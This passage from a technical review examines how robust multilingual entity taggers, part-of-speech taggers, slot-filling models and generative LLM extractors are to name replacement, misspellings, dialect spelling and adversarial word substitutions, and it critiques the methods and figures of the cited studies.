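In the Asturian test set, 47.7% of name words also appear with the same labels in the Spanish training set. This was the highest overlap of the 13 language pairs, and the lowest was 4.9%, between Arabic and Hindi.

### Smaller drops after transfer

The table gives the average change in F1 over the 13 target languages, in points.

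| Change to the test text | mBERT, native | mBERT, transfer | XLM-R, native | XLM-R, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Places | −3.7 | +2.2 | −2.3 | +3.4 |
| Shared names | −9.7 | −2.7 | −10.5 | −2.5 |
| Shared context words | −7.1 | −1.8 | −6.7 | −1.7 |
| Shared names and context words | −16.7 | −4.4 | −17.6 | −4.3 |

When both shared names and shared context words changed, native taggers lost about 17 points and transferred ones about 4. The pattern was the same relative to clean scores, with mBERT losing 18% of its score after native training and 6% after transfer. Manafi and Krishnaswamy cautiously conclude that transferred taggers are often more robust to certain changes, perhaps because they draw on stronger representations from the better-resourced language.

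The scores behind these averages support a less favourable reading. These are some of the mBERT results before and after the combined change:

| Target language | Source for transfer | Overlap | Native | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Arabic | 4.9% | 0.867 → 0.667 | 0.672 → 0.672 |
| Farsi | Arabic | 19.9% | 0.903 → 0.567 | 0.450 → 0.449 |
| Welsh | English | 22.1% | 0.926 → 0.750 | 0.625 → 0.616 |
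| Afrikaans | Dutch | 31.6% | 0.922 → 0.785 | 0.812 → 0.786 |
| Catalan | Spanish | 36.8% | 0.923 → 0.865 | 0.851 → 0.840 |
| Sicilian | Italian | 43.2% | 0.929 → 0.649 | 0.637 → 0.454 |
| Asturian | Spanish | 47.7% | 0.936 → 0.797 | 0.904 → 0.846 |

In Farsi, the tagger trained on Arabic lost almost nothing because it already mislabelled most names and had few correct answers to lose. It still scored lower than the native tagger, which had lost 34 points. Over all 13 languages, mBERT's average after the combined change was 0.758 with native training and 0.703 with transfer. The native tagger stayed ahead in 20 of the 26 comparisons (13 languages, two encoders). Training on labelled data in the target language, when it is available, is therefore usually better, even if the text is expected to be altered.

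Manafi and Krishnaswamy point to Aragonese and Asturian, where the native tagger scored lower on altered text than the Spanish-trained tagger did on unaltered text. When both were tested on altered text, the native mBERT tagger scored slightly higher in Aragonese (0.791 to 0.775) but lower in Asturian.

### Different sentences for each tagger

A more serious problem is that the last three changes apparently gave the native and transferred taggers different test sentences. Each change replaces words that appear in both the test file and the tagger's training file. A native tagger's training file is in the target language, so it shares far more words with the test text than a transferred tagger's source-language file does.

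The Hindi results indicate that the two taggers were tested on different sentences. Replacing shared names left the Arabic-trained tagger's score unchanged at 0.672 but lowered the Hindi-trained tagger's from 0.867 to 0.713. Hindi shares few names with Arabic, so replacing only those names is unlikely to have caused a 15-point drop.

The averages of −17 and −4 therefore measure how much each tagger's performance drops without the words it saw in training, and native taggers had seen more of the test words. The averages are useful evidence of memorisation, but they don't show which tagger performs better on a given altered sentence. Manafi and Krishnaswamy also don't report how many words they replaced in either setting.

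The first two changes are better for comparing the taggers because they use the same Wiktionary lists for every training language. With new first names, mBERT lost 1.0 point when trained in the test language and 0.9 when trained in another, which is almost the same. New place names favoured the transferred taggers, mostly because they made the text easier for those taggers.

The transferred taggers' advantage also disappears in the study's second task, in which a model reads part of a Wikipedia article and chooses its section title from four options. After Manafi and Krishnaswamy replaced shared words in the text, mBERT's accuracy fell by 5.4 points with native training and 5.5 with transfer. XLM-R's fell by 7.6 and 9.5 points, respectively. Because this is a classification task, the results are weak evidence about tagging, but they count against a general rule that transfer makes models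 more robust.

### Scores that stay the same or rise

There is almost nothing to replace between Arabic and Hindi. The two scripts share no letters, so the 4.9% overlap is presumably numbers and names in Latin letters. With both encoders, the transferred tagger's score was the same to three decimal places after each of the last three changes. These changes barely tested the tagger, but the zero differences still count towards the average for transfer. Manafi and Krishnaswamy expected little effect here and included the pair partly as a control.

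The Farsi result is harder to explain. Farsi uses a form of the Arabic script, and a fifth of the name words in its test set also occur in the Arabic training data, but replacing shared names left mBERT's score at 0.450. This is possibly because overlap is counted in single words, while replacement applies to whole names. A three-word Farsi name could share one word with Arabic and still not be replaced.

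Replacing context words had a similar pattern of effects. It lowered mBERT's transfer score by 14 points in Sicilian and 7 in Aragonese, but by less than one point in each of the other 11 languages. The average drop of 1.8 points was not statistically significant, but it is not typical of any of the languages and is not evidence that transferred taggers ignore context.

Manafi and Krishnaswamy found that replacing names sometimes raised scores. When they replaced the place names in the Sicilian test set, the Italian-trained mBERT tagger's score rose from 0.637 to 0.802 and XLM-R's from 0.608 to 0.740. They suggest that the new names were easier because they were shorter. Many place names in the test sets have three to six words, while the replacements from Wiktionary mostly have two. A tagger has fewer chances to misplace a boundary or mislabel a word in a shorter name.

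They also describe such rises as cases where transfer increases robustness, but a higher score on an easier test is not evidence of greater robustness. The native Sicilian tagger's score fell from 0.929 to 0.881 on the same kind of change, perhaps because it had learned the long place names typical of Sicilian Wikipedia and gained less from simpler ones. Excluding Sicilian reduces mBERT's average gain from new place names from 2.2 points to about 1.

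### How far to trust the numbers

WikiANN's labels are automatic, so some phrases labelled as names in these tests are not names. The third change can move a mislabelled phrase into a sentence that was correct. The dataset may also inflate native taggers' scores on clean text. Manafi and Krishnaswamy divided their data into four parts for training and one for testing, and Wikipedia contains many nearly identical sentences about villages and footballers. If near-copies ended up on both sides, a native tagger could score very well by memorising them, then do much worse when the familiar words disappeared. Native scores of up to 0.958 in languages as small as Aragonese fit this explanation.

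The lists of replacement names may also have faults. Lignos and colleagues examined the names that Wikidata stores for a few lower-resourced languages and found that many were not in those languages. Manafi and Krishnaswamy used Wiktionary, which may be more or less accurate. If a list labelled "Breton" contained French names, the test would be easier for a tagger trained on French.

The scoring is also unusual. They computed F1 on selected sentences, apparently chosen for the words they share with the training data, rather than on the whole test set. If the selection differed between the two settings, even the clean scores of native and transferred taggers would cover different sentences. They also treat B-LOC and I-LOC as separate classes and average over classes, so these scores are not the entity F1 that most other studies report. Shorter place names contain fewer I-LOC words, which changes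 what the average covers.

The substitutes for context words were often poor. For each word, the program took the vector the encoder produces for that word alone and looked for the allowed word with the closest vector. In English examples illustrating the method, "hijackers" becomes "triumphs" and "population" becomes "parted" with mBERT, while "hijackers" becomes "males" with XLM-R. A native speaker of Farsi checked the substitutes in that language and found that many rhymed with the original word or shared pieces with it but did not have a similar meaning.

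This matters for the largest drop in the study, the 34 points that the native mBERT tagger lost in Farsi. Changing only the context words accounts for nearly 30 of those points, and changing only the names for 4. XLM-R lost only 11 points in Farsi when context words changed. Each encoder seems to have supplied its own substitutes, so mBERT may have lost more only because its substitutes made worse sentences.

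Overlap still correlates with the effect of replacing shared names, at about 0.6 for mBERT and 0.8 for XLM-R across the 13 pairs. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a higher overlap means more names to replace. Overlap correlates less strongly with clean transfer scores, at 0.5 to 0.6. For example, the mBERT tagger trained on Italian scored lower in Sicilian, with an overlap of 43%, than the one trained on Arabic did in Hindi.

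### Foreign names in English novels

IQT Labs, part of the not-for-profit investor IQT, which works for the United States' national security agencies, audited an XLM-R tagger by changing only the names in English text. Calix and Ben-Joseph explain in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models* that the auditors took 13 classic English novels with annotated characters and replaced the characters' names at random with names from other languages. In *Anne of Green Gables*, for example, "Anne" could become "Анастасия", in Cyrillic letters (Fischer, *Interrogating RoBERTa*).

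They compared languages by recall:

recall ratio = recall with names from another language / recall with English names

To decide whether a difference amounted to bias, the team behind the 2022 experiment applied the four-fifths rule, which American courts use in discrimination cases. A ratio between 0.8 and 1 passes. They found no bias against names from any widely spoken language they tried. Only names from Saisiyat, a language spoken by a small community in northern Taiwan, fell below 0.8. Fischer writes that the team tried more than a dozen languages before finding this failure, whereas Manafi and Krishnaswamy describe the published experiment as covering eight foreign languages.

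The rule is lenient. A tagger that found 90% of English names could miss 28% of the names from another language and still pass. Agarwal and colleagues' recurrent network would probably have passed with Vietnamese names, although its F1 fell by more than 12 points on them. Recall also doesn't count false positives. The audit shows that performance did not collapse for most names, but it doesn't show that the tagger treated them equally.

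Calix and Ben-Joseph attributed the failure to rare word pieces. The Saisiyat names contained a colon followed by a vertical bar and an apostrophe, a sequence they thought must be very rare in XLM-R's training text. To test this, they added the sequence to names from other languages, and recall fell for every language. Adding "son", a common ending of English surnames, raised recall, so a tagger would find "Sofíason" more reliably than "Sofía".

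The experiment supports the auditors' explanation better than the simpler idea that XLM-R fails on languages it has never seen. They also tested names from Amis, another Taiwanese language outside XLM-R's training data, and found no similar failure. But the added sequence consists entirely of punctuation, so it may have made the tagger misjudge where a name ended. In that case, the result is more about punctuation inside names than about unusual syllables. A control with a rare sequence of ordinary letters would have helped to separate these two explanations.

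Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, turned the audit into a test that others can repeat on new models, keeping the list of names secret so that developers can't train on it. They ran it on three public taggers, including a multilingual one and a French one. They define multilingual robustness narrowly, as differences in performance between sets of person names that are common in different languages. They cite Facebook's failure to flag posts about the armed group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili, which they suspect began with a failure to recognise the group's name. But a tagger could pass a test of foreign personal names in English sentences and still miss an organisation in a Somali post.

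### Everyday errors after training in English

Manafi and Krishnaswamy removed words that a tagger might have memorised. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) instead added mistakes that people make. They trained taggers only on English and tested them in several languages.

The test errors came from Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor changes a few characters in a sentence, the old word is probably an error and the new one its correction. The researchers kept pairs of sentences that differed by fewer than five words, discarded changes to numbers and punctuation, and built a dictionary for each language that lists errors and their frequencies. In Spanish, the entry for *de* ("of") lists *del* with a probability of 0.52 and *se* with 0.32. Many of the errors are therefore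 real words in the wrong place. A program then altered between one and four words in each test sentence.

Language experts judged whether a hurried, careless or non-native writer could plausibly have written the altered sentences, and whether the labels were still correct. They first compared versions with 5%, 10% and 20% of the words altered, and the researchers adopted the most realistic rate for each language, which was 20% for German, 10% for French and Spanish, and 5% for Hindi. The researchers dropped Chinese and Japanese because the experts found only 86% and 92% of the sentences realistic, respectively. Few other researchers studying taggers have checked their altered text in several languages.

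The scores below are averages over the languages and five training runs. MultiATIS++ contains requests for flight information, and MultiSNIPS contains commands to a voice assistant. In both, the tagger has to fill slots such as the destination.

| Dataset | XLM-R, clean → noisy | mBERT, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiANN (names) | 0.741 → 0.695 | 0.739 → 0.694 |
| MultiATIS++ (slots) | 0.715 → 0.623 | 0.650 → 0.552 |
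| MultiSNIPS (slots) | 0.680 → 0.616 | 0.591 → 0.537 |

The average loss was 6.6 points. Accuracy on sentence-level tasks, such as recognising what a user wants, fell by about 2 points. Cooper Stickland and colleagues suggest that the losses differ because a tagger has to label a misspelt word that a sentence classifier can ignore.

Much of the noise in WikiANN may have missed the names, so the smaller drop there doesn't mean that names withstand noise better than slots. The program could alter only words in its error dictionary. Common words such as *de* have many recorded errors, but rare surnames probably have none. Some names were altered, such as "Houston", which became "Housten".

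The researchers also counted the words outside any slot that XLM-R wrongly labelled as part of one in MultiATIS++:

| Language | Noise rate | False labels, clean | False labels, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20% | 208 | 315 |
| Spanish | 10% | 262 | 358 |
| French | 10% | 334 | 413 |
| Hindi | 5% | 460 | 671 |

Hindi had the lowest noise rate and the largest increase. In a sentence of 15 words, the rule alters up to three words in German but only one in Hindi. This lower rate can't explain why Hindi did worst, and if anything it made the gap smaller. Hindi's distance from English is a likelier cause, since the Hindi tagger was already the weakest on clean text. Its F1 on noisy text was 0.429 on MultiATIS++ and 0.369 on MultiSNIPS.

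These results show that zero-shot taggers are clearly vulnerable to noise, but the study had no native taggers for comparison, so it can't show whether transfer increases or reduces the damage. The WikiANN average also appears to include English, where no transfer takes place. The study's main purpose was to test a remedy, contrastive pretraining on pairs of clean and noisy sentences.

### Transfer research since 2024

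No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Manafi and Krishnaswamy's comparison or run a similar one on African languages such as Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba, none of which is in their 13 language pairs. Recent papers on transfer often use the word "robust", but usually not to mean adversarial robustness.

Politov, Shkalikov and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Projection-based Data Transfer for Cross-Lingual Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Languages*, transfer labels between languages instead of transferring the tagger. A typical system translates a sentence into a well-resourced language, finds the names in the translation and matches them to words in the original. Across two datasets and 57 languages, they found that this approach can outperform multilingual models in low-resource languages. They use "robustness" to mean good results across many languages on unaltered text.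 Noise could affect such a system differently, because translation might correct a misspelt name before tagging, or turn it into another word and leave nothing to match.

For Indian languages, the closest recent work is *BhashaSetu* (2026), which transfers from Hindi to Marathi. Both use Devanagari, so the pair avoids the problem of Arabic and Hindi. With 10 labelled Marathi examples, its method reached a macro F1 of 0.11, and with 50 it reached 0.34, twice the score of the comparison method. Its robustness test removes some of the links between Hindi and Marathi words used in training, which simulates an incomplete bilingual dictionary rather than typing errors. At scores this low, a test with altered sentences would have the same problem as in Farsi, where a weak tagger can lose very few points.

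*Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a case study of Luxembourgish, suggests that transfer from a closely related language may not be enough. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, uses the Latin script and has a fairly strong online presence, but transfer alone still had substantial limits. Transfer worked best when combined with data made specifically for Luxembourgish.

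*OpenNER 1.0* (2024) brings more than 30 hand-labelled datasets in over 50 languages into one format. Comparing native and transferred taggers on the same altered sentences from these datasets would at least avoid the doubts about WikiANN's automatic labels.

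## Part-of-speech taggers and slot-filling models

Part-of-speech taggers and slot-filling models can use the same encoders as entity taggers, but altered text harms them differently. An entity tagger labels most words O, whereas a part-of-speech tagger must label every word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Most direct attacks on these taggers date from 2020 to 2023, while the work from 2024 and 2025 discussed here is mainly about dialects.

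### When a new word needs a new tag

Replacing a word can make its original tag wrong. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attack that changes "I am a writer" to "I fires a writer". "Am" is an auxiliary here and "fires" is a main verb, so the original tag is wrong. Another example changes "Stocks kept falling" to "Stocks went falling". The tag stays correct because "kept" and "went" are both past-tense verbs, although the new sentence is odd.

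Whether a word substitution preserves the labels also depends on the tag set. Universal tags, a short list shared by many languages, label both "walks" and "walked" as verbs. The Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection of English text, has separate tags for the two forms. Finer labels also record case, number and gender, so in Polish the change from *Warszawa* to *Warszawie* preserves the universal tag but not the case label. In languages that mark more of these features with word endings, fewer substitutions preserve all the labels.

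### Character attacks in English

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa to assign 17 universal tags in English and altered up to 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in each test sentence. The model's accuracy on clean text was 96.7%. Always choosing the most common tag would score about 16%.

| Attack | "attacks" becomes | 20% of words | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling by sound | attaks | 90.6 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
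| Last letter removed | attack | 88.6 | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| Inner letters shuffled | aacttks | 86.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| Errors from Wikipedia edits | attacs | 85.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |
| Vowels removed | ttcks | 85.2 | 61.5 | 44.7 |
| Keyboard errors | attaxks | 85.1 | 62.4 | 41.0 |
| Symbols inserted | at:ta:ck:s | 81.4 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| Look-alike characters | attacķṣ | 80.5 | 48.1 | 22.4 |

The table ranks attacks of unequal strength, because at higher levels some also change more letters within each word. Eger and Benz found that the damage grew roughly in line with the total number of edits.

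Removing the last letter is the most informative attack because it changes so little. At the lowest level, it lowered accuracy by 8 points. If all the new errors fell on the altered words, which made up at most a fifth of the text, the tagger mislabelled at least 40% of them. This is plausible because English puts much of its grammar at the ends of words. Some shortened words also become other words with different tags, such as "and" becoming "an" or "they" becoming "the". Only the original tag is still scored as correct, though a reader could usually work it out from the sentence.

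Eger and Benz left out an attack that joins neighbouring words, because the joined word would have no proper tag. They kept one that can insert spaces inside words, which may cause a similar problem.

Training on altered text helped mainly when the tagger was tested on the same attack it was trained on. The average gain, measured relative to the clean score, was 16 points in that case, 4 points after training on a mixture of all the other attacks, and 1 point after training on a single different attack.

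### Misspellings in 14 languages

Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023), in *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, tested recurrent taggers in 14 languages that use the Latin alphabet, including Basque, Finnish, Irish, Maltese and Turkish. They put one typing error in each chosen word, based on the language's keyboard layout, and chose only content words such as nouns and verbs, because a single error can make a short function word unrecognisable. They repeated every test ten times. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

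| Content words misspelt | Universal tags | Language-specific tags | Grammatical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 87.8 | 83.4 |
| Half | 83.7 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| All | 77.3 | 70.9 | 65.7 |

Scores fell more for the finer labels, by 17 to 18 points compared with 12 for universal tags, as would be expected if the finer labels depend more on exact word endings. But the three columns cover slightly different sets of languages, because three of the treebanks have no language-specific tags and one has no grammatical features.

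Wrong tags can cause further errors in programs that use them. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares gave predicted tags to parsers, which work out how the words of a sentence depend on one another. With every content word misspelt, one parser analysed 67% of words correctly from the words alone. Adding predicted universal tags lowered its score to 62%. Tags predicted from the correctly spelt text raised it to 72%, so tags could help the parser, but the tagger made too many errors on misspelt text.

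### Rewriting whole sentences

Han and colleagues avoid the problem of outdated labels by discarding the original ones. Their attack trains a generator, a network that rewrites the whole sentence, to mislead tagger A, a recurrent network with a CRF layer. Two taggers of different designs, B and C, supply the presumed correct labels. The generator earns a higher reward when B and C agree with each other but not with A:

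attack reward = agreement(B, C) − agreement(A, B) − agreement(A, C)

(The paper calls this function a measure of difference, but the signs are correct only if it measures agreement.) Two other terms reward fluency and closeness in meaning to the original sentence.

On the Penn Treebank, A made at least one error in 89% of the rewritten sentences and 46% of the originals. These figures treat the tags from B and C as correct and cover only sentences on which the two agreed. Annotators who checked 50 rewritten sentences found errors in 52%. Leaving out the sentences on which B and C disagreed may explain part of the gap between 89% and 52%, but the two taggers probably also made some of the same mistakes.

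The annotators judged 8.1% of A's word labels wrong in the rewritten sentences, compared with an error rate of about 2.5% on the ordinary test set, so the attack found real weaknesses. When it changed "Stocks kept falling" to "But stocks went falling", A labelled "But" a proper noun. A made the same mistake with "The" in "The market went". Both sentences are awkward, but the correct tags would be clear to a reader. Raters gave the rewritten sentences 3.88 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.64 for the originals. Retraining A with 1,000 rewritten sentences raised its accuracy on the ordinary test set from 97.55% to 97.68%.

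### Dialect spellings

Dialects provide a natural test of spelling variation. A Swiss German writer may use *ond* for standard German *und* ("and") and *gsi* for *gewesen* ("been"). A tokeniser built for standard German handles these legitimate spellings much as it handles typing errors. Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023), in *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, show that a German tokeniser splits the standard *alemannische* ("Alemannic") into *al*, *emann* and *ische*, but the Alsatian *alemànnischi* into *al*, *em*, *à*, *nn*, *isch* and *i*.

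Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages by Injecting Character-Level Noise*, tried a simple remedy. They deleted, replaced or inserted one random character in 15% of the words in the training text, then tested the taggers on unaltered text in another language. These are mBERT's accuracies in percent:

| Training → test language | Without noise | With noise |
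|---|---|---|
| German → Swiss German | 73.1 | 77.1 |
| Finnish → Karelian | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| Swedish → Faroese | 84.8 | 87.6 |
| French → Old French | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| German → Karelian | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| German → Old French | 44.1 | 38.3 |

Noise helped transfer between closely related languages but often not between distant ones, which share few words that differ only in spelling. The gain was largest for a BERT model trained only on German, whose accuracy on Swiss German rose from 50.7% to 72.8%. Further pretraining on unlabelled Swiss German text instead raised it to 72.1%, and combining the two methods raised it to 82.1%.

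The tagger's errors show why noise works. Without noise, the tagger had learned that unfamiliar words are usually names, adjectives or foreign words. This rule works in standard German, where nearly every article and conjunction is familiar, but it fails in a dialect that spells them differently. Adding noise during training made some common words unfamiliar, so the tagger had to rely more on the neighbouring words. Its errors on the word *gsi* alone fell by 434, or 98%.

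The noise did not have to imitate Swiss German to help. Most of the words with the largest gains differ from their standard forms by more than one edit. Adding a CRF layer slightly lowered accuracy both with and without noise.

### How the share of split words predicts accuracy

Blaschke and colleagues extended the experiment to German, Dutch, Norwegian, French, Spanish, Arabic and Finnish and their relatives, with noise in up to 95% of the training words. Their best predictor of accuracy was the gap between training and test text in how often the tokeniser splits words:

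split word ratio difference = |share of training words split − share of test words split|

Dialect words usually split more often than standard ones. Noise raises the share of split words in the training text, so the tagger learns to label words from fragments, as it must do in the dialect. Too much noise overshoots and also damages the training text. Accuracy, in percent, therefore tends to rise and then fall:

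| Training → test language | Model | No noise | 15% | 35% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German → Alsatian | German BERT | 44 | 71 | 76 | 77 |
| Norwegian Bokmål → West Norwegian | Norwegian BERT | 33 | 59 | 66 | 59 |
| Norwegian Bokmål → West Norwegian | XLM-R | 67 | 62 | 61 | 57 |
| Standard Arabic → Egyptian Arabic | mBERT | 59 | 61 | 60 | 47 |
| Finnish → Ostrobothnian Finnish | XLM-R | 81 | 85 | 86 | 84 |

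In West Norwegian, noise lowered one model's accuracy and doubled another's, though the doubled accuracy only matched XLM-R's without noise. The dialect alone therefore doesn't determine whether noise helps.

The evidence that split words predict transfer is also limited, because the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each language pair and model, over 30 training runs with different amounts of noise. For Egyptian Arabic with mBERT, the correlation was −0.91, meaning that accuracy rose as the gap in split words shrank. The measure is thus useful for choosing a noise level, but these correlations don't show that it can predict which dialect will be hardest to tag. Some of the correlation probably comes from the heaviest noise, which both widens the gap and spoils the training text. For the Finnish dialects with XLM-R, the correlations were weakly positive and not statistically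 significant.

The share of the dialect's word pieces that also occurred in the training text was a much poorer predictor. A shared piece may belong to a noun in one language and a verb in the other, so recognising it doesn't necessarily help the model choose the right tag.

### Slot filling

In the request "Show me flights from Lyon to Bergen on Friday", a slot-filling model labels "Lyon" as the departure city, "Bergen" as the destination and "Friday" as the date, whereas an entity tagger would label both cities as locations. Replacing "Lyon" with "Leeds" preserves the slot labels, but swapping "from" and "to" reverses the two city labels, even though neither word belongs to a slot. An error in a short word such as "to" can therefore remove the only clue that distinguishes the two cities.

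*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) reports that BERT models were vulnerable to many kinds of noise found in real systems. Training on several kinds at once raised average slot F1 by 15 points, but abbreviations, synonyms and paraphrases remained difficult. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (2023) introduces a test set of requests with typing errors, speech errors, paraphrases, and extra or missing words. Models trained on clean text also did significantly worse on this set.

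The study by Cooper Stickland and colleagues is still the best evidence on typing errors in several languages. A 2025 competition tested dialects, using the same 500 requests in Bokmål, one of Norway's two written standards, and in ten dialect translations. *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?* (Blaschke, Körner and Plank, 2025) compared three kinds of training data for the competition. The score ranges cover three encoders, and the scores are averaged over Bokmål and the dialects, so they don't show how much dialect spelling alone lowers performance.

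| Training data | Accuracy on the user's intent | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| About 43,000 English requests | 92–95% | 0.77–0.81 |
| The same requests, machine-translated into Bokmål | 96–97% | 0.54–0.55 |
| About 3,000 Norwegian requests, mostly in dialect | 93–94% | 0.77–0.83 |

Translated training data improved intent recognition but lowered slot F1 by more than 20 points. The gap largely disappeared under a lenient score that accepts partly correct spans, so the models were mostly misplacing slot boundaries. The likely cause, according to *HiTZ at VarDial 2025 NorSID* (2024), is the automatic transfer of slot labels to the translations, which the competition's organisers also considered poor. Anyone who trained only on this data could easily have attributed the low slot scores to the dialects instead of the label errors.

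Adding character noise to the translated training data generally helped. The most robust slot predictions came from a model assembled from the layers of two others, one trained on English and one on the mostly dialectal requests. The team's best slot F1 was 0.856. Similar work has begun on Bavarian, where *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025) uses three test sets to cover variation within the dialect.

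### What carries over from entity recognition

The effect of misspellings carries over best from named-entity recognition to part-of-speech tagging and slot filling, because all three tasks can use the same tokenisers and a single edit can turn a familiar word into an unfamiliar one in any of them. Lower-casing tests by Mayhew and colleagues showed that losing capitals matters much less for part-of-speech tagging than for named-entity recognition.

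The finding that new names do more damage than new context probably doesn't carry over to part-of-speech tagging or slot filling. A part-of-speech tagger doesn't have to distinguish an unfamiliar person's name from a company's, since both are proper nouns. In slot filling, the surrounding words determine whether a city, familiar or new, is the traveller's origin or destination. A fair test of either task should therefore alter function words as well as names, and recheck the labels afterwards.

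A 5-point drop in part-of-speech accuracy is not comparable to a 5-point drop in entity F1. Accuracy counts every word, including easy ones such as "the", so the drop means one more wrong label in every 20 words. Entity F1 ignores correctly labelled words outside names, so far fewer mistakes can cause the same drop.

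## Generative language models that extract entities

A generative language model can extract entities without any training for the task. Given a sentence and an instruction, it writes out the names with their types. It doesn't label each word, so a program has to match its output to the sentence before computing F1. Altered text can make this matching fail and lower the score even when the model has identified the entities correctly.

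### From a list of names to a score

In *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?*, Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026) asked models to list names paired with their types. Their program then searched the sentence for each name, recorded its position and discarded any name without an exact match.

When a name appears more than once in a text, the position of the extracted entity is ambiguous. The method in *Unified Structure Generation for Universal Information Extraction* (2022) assigns each name to its first occurrence that hasn't already been matched. In "Washington left Washington on Friday", a model that lists the city before the person would get both positions wrong under this rule, even though it found both names and typed them correctly.

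Misspelt names cause a problem that encoders don't have. Suppose a typing error changes the earlier example to "Ekeus heads for Bahgdad." An encoder labels the word as it stands. A generative model may write "Baghdad" instead, silently correcting the error, and this string is not in the sentence. The score then depends on what the program does with unmatched names:

| Output | Unmatched names | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
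|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder labels "Bahgdad" a location | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model lists "Ekeus" and "Baghdad" | Discarded | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Model lists "Ekeus" and "Baghdad" | Counted as false positives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Model lists only "Ekeus" | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

A model that corrects the name scores no better than one that misses it, and scores worse under the stricter rule. The corrected name may well be more useful to a search engine, but a program that blacks out names in a document needs their exact positions. It is unclear how often models make such corrections, and therefore how much of a measured drop comes from them.

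Exact matching could also affect scores differently across languages. A model that returns the dictionary form *Warszawa* for *Warszawie* would be marked wrong on clean Polish text, an error that rarely arises in English. If "Paris" contains a Cyrillic "а" and the model returns it in Latin letters, the match fails even though the two strings look identical.

*RUIE* (2024) reports extractions that differed from the labels by only one or two words and were still clear to a reader, and calls for a more nuanced measure. But a looser rule that allows one wrong character would accept the province 陕西 (Shaanxi) for 山西 (Shanxi). It would be more informative to keep exact matching and also report how many answers the program failed to match, on clean and on altered text.

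### The prompt as a source of variation

A generative model takes its entity types from the prompt, whereas an encoder's are fixed during training, so the prompt's wording can change a generative model's score even when the input text is unchanged. Golde and colleagues tested three language models on seven multilingual datasets without making their own changes to the text. Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) averaged an F1 of 0.543, Qwen3 (32 billion) averaged 0.503, and GPT-5 averaged 0.347, a result they call surprisingly weak.

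Golde and colleagues' prompt may partly explain GPT-5's score of 0.347. They asked the model to choose the most specific type it could, for example "Quantum Theory" instead of "Scientific Concept". However, only each dataset's own types count as correct, and some are as broad as "person". They write that they also supplied each dataset's list of types, but a model that followed the instruction to be specific could still lose points for precise answers. The score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 is bad at finding names.

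For the same reason, a robustness test with a single prompt measures only one combination of model and wording. Repeating the test with several prompts would show whether the drop in performance comes from the model or from the prompt's wording.

### Replacing one word

Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions*, extended their gradient-based attack on BERT to two generative models, using only English text. The attack replaces the words it ranks as most important, whether they are part of a name or the surrounding context.

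They fine-tuned the first model, T5-large (770 million parameters), to answer in sentences such as "John Sterling is a Person". Because the attack requires a score for each word, they froze T5's encoder, added an ordinary labelling layer and attacked this substitute. They then gave the altered sentences to the generative version. Replacing at most one word per sentence lowered its F1 on English MultiCoNER from 0.472 to 0.380, a relative drop of 20%. RockNER's method, which replaces every name and up to three other words, lowered it slightly more, to 0.369.

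In one example, changing "John Sterling" to "George Sterling" made T5 label the New York Yankees as a location. Encoders can also mislabel names that the attack did not change.

The second model was Llama 2 7B Chat, which they tested on CoNLL-2003:

| Method | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| RockNER | 26.7% | 40.2% |
| Jin and colleagues, one word | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| Random choice of one word | 18.2% | 19.7% |

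Choosing the word carefully raised the success rate by only 7 percentage points over choosing it at random. Jin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model mislabels at least one entity afterwards, and they don't mention excluding sentences it already got wrong. They also don't report Llama 2's score on the unaltered sentences, so some of these successes may be errors the model was already making before the attack.

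BERT's rate under the one-word attack was higher, at 36%, but this does not show that Llama 2 was more robust. Replacing one word changed 11% of the words in BERT's sentences and nearly 20% in Llama 2's, so the two models probably did not receive the same sentences. Both generative models were also small and are now old.

### English tests from 2025

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on English Wikipedia sentences with eight entity types. GPT-4o altered the sentences in 17 ways, producing about 100 altered sentences for each. Annotators rejected sentences that were not fluent, then labelled the rest without seeing the original labels. This procedure checks label preservation more strictly than most of the encoder studies did.

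Their measure is not a drop in F1. For N pairs of sentences, where oᵢ is the F1 on an original sentence and mᵢ the F1 on its altered version, they compute:

U = 100 × (|m₁ − o₁| + … + |m_N − o_N|) / N

Improvements count as much as losses. If one sentence rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and another falls from 1.0 to 0.5, U is 50 although the average F1 has not moved. These are some of the results, with BERT for comparison:

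| Change | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and terms from other regions | 25.1 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
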